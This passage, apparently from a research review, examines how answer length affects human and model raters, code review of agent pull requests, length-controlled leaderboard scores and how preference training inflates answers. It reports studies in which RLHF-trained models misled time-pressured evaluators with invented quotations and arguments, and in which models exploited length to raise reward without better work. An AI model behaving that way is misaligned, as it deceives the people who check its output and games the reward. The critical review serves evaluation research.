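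Several 2026 experiments compared giving people an explanation with giving them none, but did not isolate the effect of length. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37% of questions right on their own and 50% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further, although confidence rose over the course of the task. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

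The effect on confidence is not universal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports average confidence of 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.78 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict. The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. This fits the cost model, in which added words help only if they give the checker something to check against.

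### Judging under a time limit

The best-known experiment on preference training and human error put its evaluators under time pressure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training that uses a reward model. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and could see the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

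The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

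The models had barely improved at the tasks, and the evaluators spent no less time checking. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Evaluators could not read the whole passage in the time allowed, so they had to search it for the relevant part or trust the argument. This time limit is an extreme version of the ten-minute limit in the cost model, and it makes a well-written false argument especially dangerous.

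Wen and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that longer outputs explain the result, because they neither report that outputs grew nor compare outputs of equal length. After reading the outputs and the evaluators' comments, they attribute the result to the trained models inventing more convincing quotations and statistics and arguing more consistently for wrong answers. The trained models' incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed.

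The training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check whether it was. When they fixed these faults for the general reward and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and no longer fell as reward rose.

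They repaired only that setting and didn't repeat the human study. The original figures still show that people under time pressure accepted many wrong outputs from these particular models, but are poor evidence that ordinary preference training has the same effect, or one of the same size.

The code for the programming task limited outputs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this pushed the model to write denser programs, which were harder for people to read. If they are right, the limit made the programs harder to check.

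### Reviewing code

Programmers worried about the size of code changes long before models wrote any. On most projects, a change arrives as a pull request, which someone has to review before it becomes part of the program. People who advise keeping pull requests small usually cite a 2006 study of code review at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software. SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. The reviewers may have missed more defects in those changes, or the changes may have contained long stretches of routine code with few defects to find.

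DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that the median pull request at more than 400 organisations grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. DX calls this "nearly doubled", but the increase is 64%. DX sells tools for measuring developers' work, and the report is a newsletter post with few details of method. DX attributes the growth to wordy AI code. Developers at these companies reported that AI now writes about half their code, up from 27% in the first quarter of 2026, but DX doesn't compare the size of AI-written and human-written pull requests.

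Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) made this comparison in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* and found the opposite of what DX's explanation would predict. They analysed 24,014 pull requests by AI agents and 5,081 by people, all accepted and all from open-source projects. The agents' changes were typically smaller and touched fewer files, with a modest difference in lines added and larger differences in lines deleted and files touched. They also report that human pull requests typically contained more commits (separately saved steps), yet their totals work out at an average of 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one. A small number of agent pull requests with very many commits could explain the discrepancy.

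Both findings could be true. The data on agents date from November 2025 or earlier and exclude every pull request that a reviewer rejected, which may include the most bloated ones. Company engineers may also give agents larger jobs than open-source contributors do. Agents could write compact changes and still raise the median if engineers used them for work they would previously have split up or never attempted.

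Larger changes seem to fare worse in review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues that related the size of agents' pull requests to their chance of acceptance and to friction in review. The pattern held for every agent.

Measuring the reviewer's effort is harder, because project records show when a pull request opened and closed but not how long anyone spent reading it. A change that waits two days in a queue and takes 20 minutes to review has a merge time of two days. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), a model using only what was known at submission explained 12% of the variation in merge time and was off by 24 hours on average. Merge time also depends on automated tests, release schedules and reviewers' availability. The number of review comments was more closely related than merge time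 to the size and spread of the change. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also reports that comments and reviews track the size of a change better than merge time does.

Whether coding agents appear to make more work for reviewers can depend on the measure used. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from humans, with the largest gap for Devin. Yet agents' pull requests merged faster overall, perhaps because developers gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, simple and well-defined tasks. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort* also found slightly more discussion of agents' changes, but a longer median merge time.

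Comments are an imperfect measure of reading time. A reviewer can read 500 lines carefully and write nothing, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a finding that most rejected agent pull requests were closed without any comment on a specific line. Comments also don't reveal the defects a reviewer misses, which are the part of the burden of checking that matters most once the code is in use.

None of this shows that size itself causes the extra effort. The pull-request studies observe whatever changes people and agents submitted, and difficult tasks tend to need more code and would attract more discussion at any length. A direct test would give reviewers compact and padded versions of the same fix, with the same planted defects, then time the reviews and count the defects found.

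### Deciding what to skip

A checker can also save time by verifying only some of the claims, if there is a good way to choose them. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimated how much this could save on six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund, screening names against a list and summarising a filing. Four models did each task three times in each of three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite the source passage for every item, state its confidence, and decline where the document had no answer. The third added a pass in which the model checked its own work.

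Ahuja assumed that a reviewer inspects the least confident items first and stops at a threshold. Ahuja set the threshold on half of the cases, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of items after review, and then applied it to the other half. With the plain set-up, the reviewer had to inspect all of the output. With citations and stated confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 configurations (combinations of model and task). Self-checking reduced the share to 44% but took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain set-up, and the limit held in 16 of 20. Ahuja calls self-checking the only set-up that broke the limit, but the limit held in only one fewer configuration than it did without self-checking.

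The 100% follows from the rule rather than from anything reviewers did. The rule sorts items only by the model's stated confidence, so when a model states none, every item goes to review. A human reviewer might still start with the largest sums or the unfamiliar names. The citations could affect the 49% only indirectly, for instance by changing how confident the model was. Their more obvious benefit is making each item faster to check, but Ahuja didn't time any reviewers. The models were also no more accurate in the second set-up, where 94.8% of items were correct, compared with 96.2% in the plain one.

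In the cost model, skipping claims lowers n and citations lower t. If a checker could safely skip half the claims in the 14-claim answer, verification would take 14 minutes instead of 28. Another 100 words of citations and confidence ratings would add 25 seconds of reading.

Skipping claims is safe only if the confidence ratings are reliable, and these were weak. They averaged 0.63 in the second set-up on Steyvers and colleagues' scale, where 0.5 is guessing. Ahuja requires 0.70 for use in a regulated firm. Some of the saving probably came from easy work, since every model extracted fund terms without error. Summarising real filings is closer to the long answers people get from chatbots, and the ratings scored only 0.52 on that task, so a checker who skipped the highest-rated claims would have been choosing almost at random.

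## Testing whether raters favour longer answers, and correcting their scores

People who compare two chatbot answers tend to pick the longer one. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, runs a chat application that sometimes shows users two models' answers side by side and asks which is better. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also declare a tie.

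This doesn't prove length bias, because the longer answers may have been better. Suppose raters care only about quality and pick the better answer 75% of the time, and the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65% of comparisons.

To test whether raters favour length itself, researchers have to separate length from quality. They can adjust statistically for other differences between answers, lengthen an answer without adding anything to it, or take a pair in which the better answer is longer and change the lengths so that the worse one is. Statistical adjustment is the easiest method but gives the weakest evidence, and reversing the lengths gives the strongest.

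### Regression on length

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its rankings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that ties reward scores to raters' choices in preference training, with a strength score, s, for each AI model in place of the reward. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes a version with an extra term for length:

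log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + g × z

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The length difference is z, and g is the weight that best fits the votes. To get z, LMSYS divides the difference in tokens by the combined length of the two answers and normalises the result. Before normalising, a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

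The fitted weight for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than one from an equally strong model would win about 56% of the time.

These weights depend on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The weight for length could likewise include the effect of something the regression leaves out. The strength scores account for differences in average quality between models, but not for an answer that is both longer and better than its model's usual work. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which lengthens an answer and can also improve it.

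More oddly, Scale AI's regression showed that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that something missing from the regression may explain the result instead.

### Padding an answer without adding content

A more direct test is to lengthen an answer and see whether raters like it better. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) repeated GPT-4's answer three times and had GPT-4 judge the result against the original. The tripled answer won less than half of the comparisons, whereas a judge that simply preferred more words would have chosen it nearly every time.

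That rules out raters simply counting words, but not a subtler bias toward length. A repeated answer is easy to spot, while the padding in the long Jupiter answer is made up of new sentences, most of them true. Padding also makes an answer worse, so a rater who moderately prefers longer answers might still reject a padded one.

Hu and colleagues also tested answers full of broad, unrelated detail, which lost heavily to the originals. Because they kept the amount of information in the two sets roughly equal, this comparison shows the effect of irrelevance rather than of extra length.

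### Reversing which document is longer

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the reversal test on practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. They used 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief or finding the clauses in a contract that a change of ownership would trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt for each level raised or lowered six traits together, including analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position.

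In the main study, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the documents. On some tasks they compared documents in pairs, and on others they scored each document against a list of criteria written by legal experts. They preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of the paired comparisons, but on the scored tasks the higher-level document received the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

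However, the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a rater could have matched the intended order almost perfectly by counting words and ignoring the law. On a typical task, the excellent document was twice as long as the intermediate one.

The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. In half of the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other, and at 238 words a minute those extra words alone would take two and a half minutes to read. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers had sometimes read it already, but they probably made many of their choices after only skimming. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

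A regression on these data would have missed the problem. Lawyers preferred the higher-level document in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest, and Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the gap and the result. Because the document intended to be better was also longer in nearly every pair, the original votes couldn't show whether the lawyers were responding to length or to intended quality.

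Yang and colleagues therefore invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had already seen, with one change. The excellent document stayed the same, and Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one with a target length of

T = 2E − B

where E is the number of words in the excellent document and B the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the target was 2,100, so the weaker document went from 600 words shorter to 600 words longer. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these comparisons.

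| Pair | Judgments | Preferred excellent before | Preferred excellent after | Drop in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues split it into two parts. L is the number of percentage points that the excellent document gains from being longer, and Q is its advantage from everything else. Reversing the lengths turns the gain into a loss:

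before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 70.3 − 43.7, so L is 13.3 points. Adding them gives 100 + 2Q = 70.3 + 43.7, so Q is 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. Under these equations, lawyers would choose the excellent document 57.0% of the time if both were equally long.

The estimates are imprecise because there were only twelve lawyers. The 95% range is 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q, and neither range accounts for similarities between judgments on the same task. Length could explain anywhere from less than half of the advantage to nearly all of it.

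The calculation also assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changed. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that has to write 2,100 words instead of 900 may add useful analysis. Suppose the new material was good enough to cut the excellent document's advantage by 10 points. The second equation becomes after = 50 + Q − 10 − L, which makes L 8.3 points and Q 12.0. If the new material was rambling and increased that advantage by 10 points instead, L would be 18.3 and Q only 2.0.

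For this reason, Yang and colleagues warn against reading L as a measure of bias. Good legal work often covers edge cases and competing interpretations, which takes words, so some of the 13.3 points may be a fair reward for substance. Even so, the lawyers' preference for the excellent documents depended on their being longer. A stricter test would have other lawyers confirm that the lengthened documents contained no better analysis than the originals.

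### Length bias in model judges

Models now do much of the rating that people used to do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. After adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its place in the list, they found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. This is slightly more than the bias they set out to measure, which was that a judge ranked its own answer an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it.

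The association was stronger in simulated consultations, where each model played a doctor talking to a patient. Doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 places when judges saw two turns of the conversation, and of 2.70 to 3.00 places when they saw four or more.

These results come from regression, so they don't show that the judges were wrong to prefer the longer answers. Completeness was one of the five criteria the judges had to score, and a longer medical answer may well be more complete. Doctors have not finished the review that would show whether they agree with the rankings. In an experiment cited by Ansari and colleagues, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of bias. They paired long clinical answers with unrelated questions, and some model judges still gave the answers high scores, although the extra detail could not have helped anyone.

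Hu and colleagues tried to explain why length influences a model judge. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. GPT-4's answers won 16.0% of comparisons with its ordinary ones when they told it to be concise, and 65.8% when they told it to be detailed. Tripled answers, which were longer but contained no more information, lost. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge mainly by adding information.

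Hu and colleagues' conclusion goes further than their experiments support. They measure information by conditional entropy, which rose with word count in GPT-4's answers, so a preference for detailed answers over concise ones could reflect either information or length. Only the tripled answer separates the two, and its repetition is an obvious fault in itself.

Entropy also does not measure truth, so an invented age for the Great Red Spot adds as much information, in this sense, as a correct one. A judge that rewards information is therefore not much more useful to someone checking the answer than one that rewards length.

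### People and model judges compared

Studies from 2024 found that people and models favoured longer answers to about the same degree. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers and GPT-4 judge the same 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages, with three people voting on each pair. Both groups slightly favoured the longer answer, and when the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time and people chose it slightly more often.

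The preference for longer answers weakened when the two answers differed by more than 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that very long answers sometimes contained gibberish, since models of that period often wrote these languages badly. They didn't separate length from quality, so the figures for both people and the model are raw correlations. But people and the model judged the same pairs, so comparing their figures is more informative than looking at either alone.

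Hu and colleagues also collected human votes on their English answers. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, and its detailed answers to its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. The gap between the two rates is about 51 percentage points for people and 50 for the GPT-4 judge.

Raters with similar averages can still disagree on individual prompts. Hu and colleagues reproduce an example in which the task is to decide whether a rude tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

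These results describe past model judges, which were versions of GPT-4 from 2023. People have probably changed less since then. The lawyers in JudgmentBench seem to have relied on length in 2026, and readers of long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment became more confident without judging more accurately. Replacing model judges with people would therefore not remove the problem.

### Correcting a win rate

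If raters favour longer answers, one remedy is to estimate how much length affects the score and remove that effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Developers can correct a reward model in a similar way.

The uncorrected win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. A ranking of models should not move this much when the underlying model stays the same.

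The correction begins by fitting a regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of beating the baseline = M + p × tanh(D / SD) + I

M is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. D is the difference in length between the two answers, SD is the standard deviation of those differences, and p is the weight given to length. The tanh function rises steeply around zero and levels off at 1, so another 500 characters matter less when an answer is already far longer than the other.

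The next step is to set the length term to zero and use the rest of the formula to predict the result for every instruction again. The average of these predictions is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 800 instructions of equal difficulty, so the term I can be left out. On 600 of them, the model's answers are each 600 characters longer than the baseline's, and it wins 330 comparisons (55%). On the other 200, the answers are equally long, and it wins 80 (40%). Overall it wins 410 of 800 (51%), so it appears slightly better than the baseline.

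The standard deviation of the length differences is 260 characters, so the length feature is tanh(600 / 260), or 0.98, for the longer answers and zero for the rest. Answers of equal length give M = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405. For the longer answers, the log-odds are ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.201, so p is (0.201 + 0.405) / 0.98, or about 0.62. Setting the length term to zero leaves only M, which gives a predicted win rate of 40% for every instruction. The length-controlled win rate is therefore 40% instead of 51%, which puts the model below the baseline.

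The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the scores of models that wrote short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Several open models with long answers fell eight places.

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for the new ranking is that it agrees more closely with Arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. But Arena didn't correct its scores for style until four months later, so its ranking still reflected any preference its voters had for longer answers. The closer agreement shows that the correction made the GPT-4 judge more like human voters, but not that it made the judge unbiased.

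### Style control on Arena

LMSYS corrects Arena's scores with the regression described earlier. It fits the strength scores and the weights for length and formatting together, then ranks models by strength alone. When it first did this in August 2024, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A year later, Scale AI found a similar effect on its own leaderboard, where controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th.

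AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each model, while Arena uses one weight for all models. A single weight is harder for any one developer to influence, but it penalises models whose extra words are useful as much as models that pad.

Arena still offers style control in late 2026. Arena's *FAQ* describes the scores as Bradley–Terry ratings with added features for style, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records changes to the method. In August 2025 Arena made uncorrected scores the default on its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This implies corrected scores were the default elsewhere.

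In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary conversation, and found two more biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that relies less on votes and also draws on what users do during a task, such as downloading a file, asking for a retry or expressing disapproval. These actions are better evidence than votes of whether the work was usable, although someone can download a file without checking it.

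### How a correction can fail

Subtracting the effect of length can also remove credit for real quality. In the example with 800 instructions, the model may have written more on 600 of them because they called for more detail. Its extra wins would then be deserved, and 40% would be too low. The adjustment for difficulty helps only if it accounts for which instructions need a long answer.

Hu and colleagues argue that length control distorts quality, because the corrected scores differ from people's choices by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair because the method is meant to predict the result at equal lengths, while the people were comparing answers of unequal length. Hu and colleagues also collected data that allow a fairer comparison. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and asked people to compare each answer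 with a reference of similar length.

| What the prompt asked GPT-4 for | GPT-4 judge, uncorrected | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concise answer | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| A detailed answer | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| A detailed, relevant and logical answer | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

In every row, the length-controlled score is closer than the uncorrected one to the human result at similar lengths, but it overcorrects. It is 5.6 points too high for the concise answers and 9.5 points too low for the answers in the last row. By the corrected score, the answers in the last row were no better than GPT-4's ordinary ones, yet people preferred them to references of similar length nearly 59% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the references, since an answer that GPT-4 has to stretch to 900 words may be worse than its ordinary answers.

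Scale AI's control for loading time carries the same risk. Applied alone, it moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. Scale AI found that reasoning versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on hard prompts, so at least some of the delay went into producing better answers.

Developers can also game a corrected score. Dubois and colleagues attacked their own method by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriately low for such useless output. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because every loss coincided with a very short answer and the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the weight the regression could give to length reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more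 than three times the uncorrected rate.

No company is likely to release a chatbot that answers in fragments, but developers have less conspicuous ways to raise their models' scores. A correction adjusts only for the features it measures, so a model can still gain votes through others. LMArena, as Arena was then called, later added a control for sentiment after noting that recent models appeared more emotionally expressive. The length correction could not adjust for this warmth, whether developers had added it to win votes or because users liked it.

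Even a perfect correction would give no credit for brevity. Two models that would tie at equal length get the same score, although one may routinely write three times as much. The lawyers in JudgmentBench typically spent under two minutes on a comparison, but a lawyer who had to sign one of those documents would have to check every additional claim in it. Neither AlpacaEval nor Arena's style control includes the time that checking takes in its score.

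## How preference training lengthens answers, and how to limit it

If raters prefer longer answers enough to shift a leaderboard by a few places, training on that preference can double the length of a model's answers. A leaderboard averages raters' choices, whereas training makes a model more likely to write whatever is predicted to score highest with raters. Singhal and colleagues traced this process in 2023, using language models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preferences.

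| Dataset | Source of preferences | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Tokens before training | Tokens after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators, general questions | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes, technical questions | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Software that wrote a deliberately worse answer | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

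Annotators preferred longer answers only mildly. On WebGPT, always picking the answer with more tokens would agree with them 55.7% of the time. The reward model agreed with them only 61.5% of the time, so length alone achieves about half of the reward model's improvement over random guessing.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair to see what it had learned. It scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. When it was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of its confident mistakes came from doing so.

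The reward model became more sensitive to length than the annotators were. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. If scores and lengths both follow bell curves, this correlation means the longer of two answers gets the higher score about three-quarters of the time.

### How a small bonus reverses a ranking

Suppose a reward model's score is the quality of an answer plus 0.2 points for every 100 tokens. The two answers about Jupiter, at roughly 50 and 330 tokens, might score as follows.

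| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Long | 1.60 | 0.66 | 2.26 |

The short answer is better by 0.4 points, but the long one scores 0.16 higher with the length bonus. Any bonus above 0.14 points per 100 tokens would put the long answer ahead. Under the formula that relates scores to choices, a lead of 0.16 means that raters prefer the long answer 54% of the time.

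Training turns that narrow lead into a habit. If the only restraint is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Singhal and colleagues normally set it to 0.04. If the model was equally likely to write either answer before training, the long one becomes e^(0.16 / 0.04), or about 55 times, more likely than the short one. The model would then write it 98% of the time. Tripling β to 0.12, the stronger setting they tried, still gives 79%. Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, and a real model chooses among far more than two answers. The arithmetic still shows how a 54% preference can produce a model that almost always writes the long version.

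### How much of the gain was length

Reward rose on all three datasets, which could mean that the answers improved or only that they got longer. To find out, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from answers getting longer.

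The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. Training lengthened WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. The stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together, and 15% of the gain remained at equal length, instead of 2%. On Stack, just over half of the gain remained, but answers there started close to the 256-token limit and had little room to grow.

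Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |tokens / L − 1|

L, the target length, is 156 tokens for WebGPT. The score depends only on length, so an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. Judges built on OpenAI models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Training | WebGPT win rate | Stack win rate | RLCD win rate |
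|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that ignored the content did about as well as one trained on thousands of preferences. This is strong evidence against the reward models, but it is also a reason to distrust the judges, which may have shared the same bias.

Length is only part of the explanation, though. On WebGPT, the length-only model beat the starting model more often than the longest-of-eight answers did, even though its answers were shorter (an average of 118 tokens, compared with 141). The model trained on learned rewards averaged 230. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty kept the length-only model from reaching its target by repeating itself, so it learned to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win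 rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

Preference training doesn't always lengthen answers. In one experiment, a reward model trained on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, and the assistant's answers didn't get longer, probably because refusals are usually both short and harmless.

### Restraining the training itself

Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of limiting length without changing the preference data. They strengthened the drift penalty, rescaled the rewards, skipped updates on long outputs, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. On WebGPT, three of these methods worked, shortening answers from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. Judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary training in 45% to 49% of comparisons, so the methods could remove much of the length with a modest loss in judged quality.

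No method worked on all three datasets. The explicit length penalty and skipping long outputs each stopped the reward from rising on two of them. In every successful run, answers were still longer than the starting model's. These failures suggest that the reward models had few features other than length for training to improve.

### Tests on newer models

Later experiments show that the problem persisted in models after 2023. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another. The average answer length on a set of hard chat prompts doubled, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a rescaled reward that discourages needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens and the model's score on those prompts still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require longer answers.

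Reward models can also learn to favor longer answers from data that contain no deliberate preference for length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard reward model trained on such data. The paper's own method reduced this only to 0.468, the lowest correlation among the methods it compared. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes writing style, especially length, as what models most commonly exploit to raise their reward without doing better work.

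The length bias in reward models no longer always favors longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length (both averaged under 190 words), and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A sound reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

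An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer no more often than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

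Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models, penalised padding in mathematics, yet its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) on a broader benchmark. Some of that correlation may come from prompts that call for long answers, but a single overall figure would have hidden the penalty in mathematics.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial assistants. It shows that the mechanism still operates, but not how strongly it affects those assistants.

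### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs without a reward model, minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

r(y) = β × log(P(y) / P₀(y))

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. P(y) is the probability of an answer y under the model being trained, and P₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts a difference in score into a predicted chance of winning, as it does for reward models, and β again controls how far the model drifts from the starting model. The loss falls as P(w)/P₀(w) rises relative to P(l)/P₀(l), so r(y) acts as an implicit reward.

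Length enters because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

r(y) = β × the sum over tokens of log(P(token) / P₀(token))

The implicit reward adds up one term per token, so a longer answer can score higher even when training has raised the probability of each of its tokens less. With β at 0.1, a 100-token answer whose tokens have each gained 0.10 in log probability has an implicit reward of 1.0. A 300-token answer whose tokens have each gained 0.05 has a reward of 1.5.

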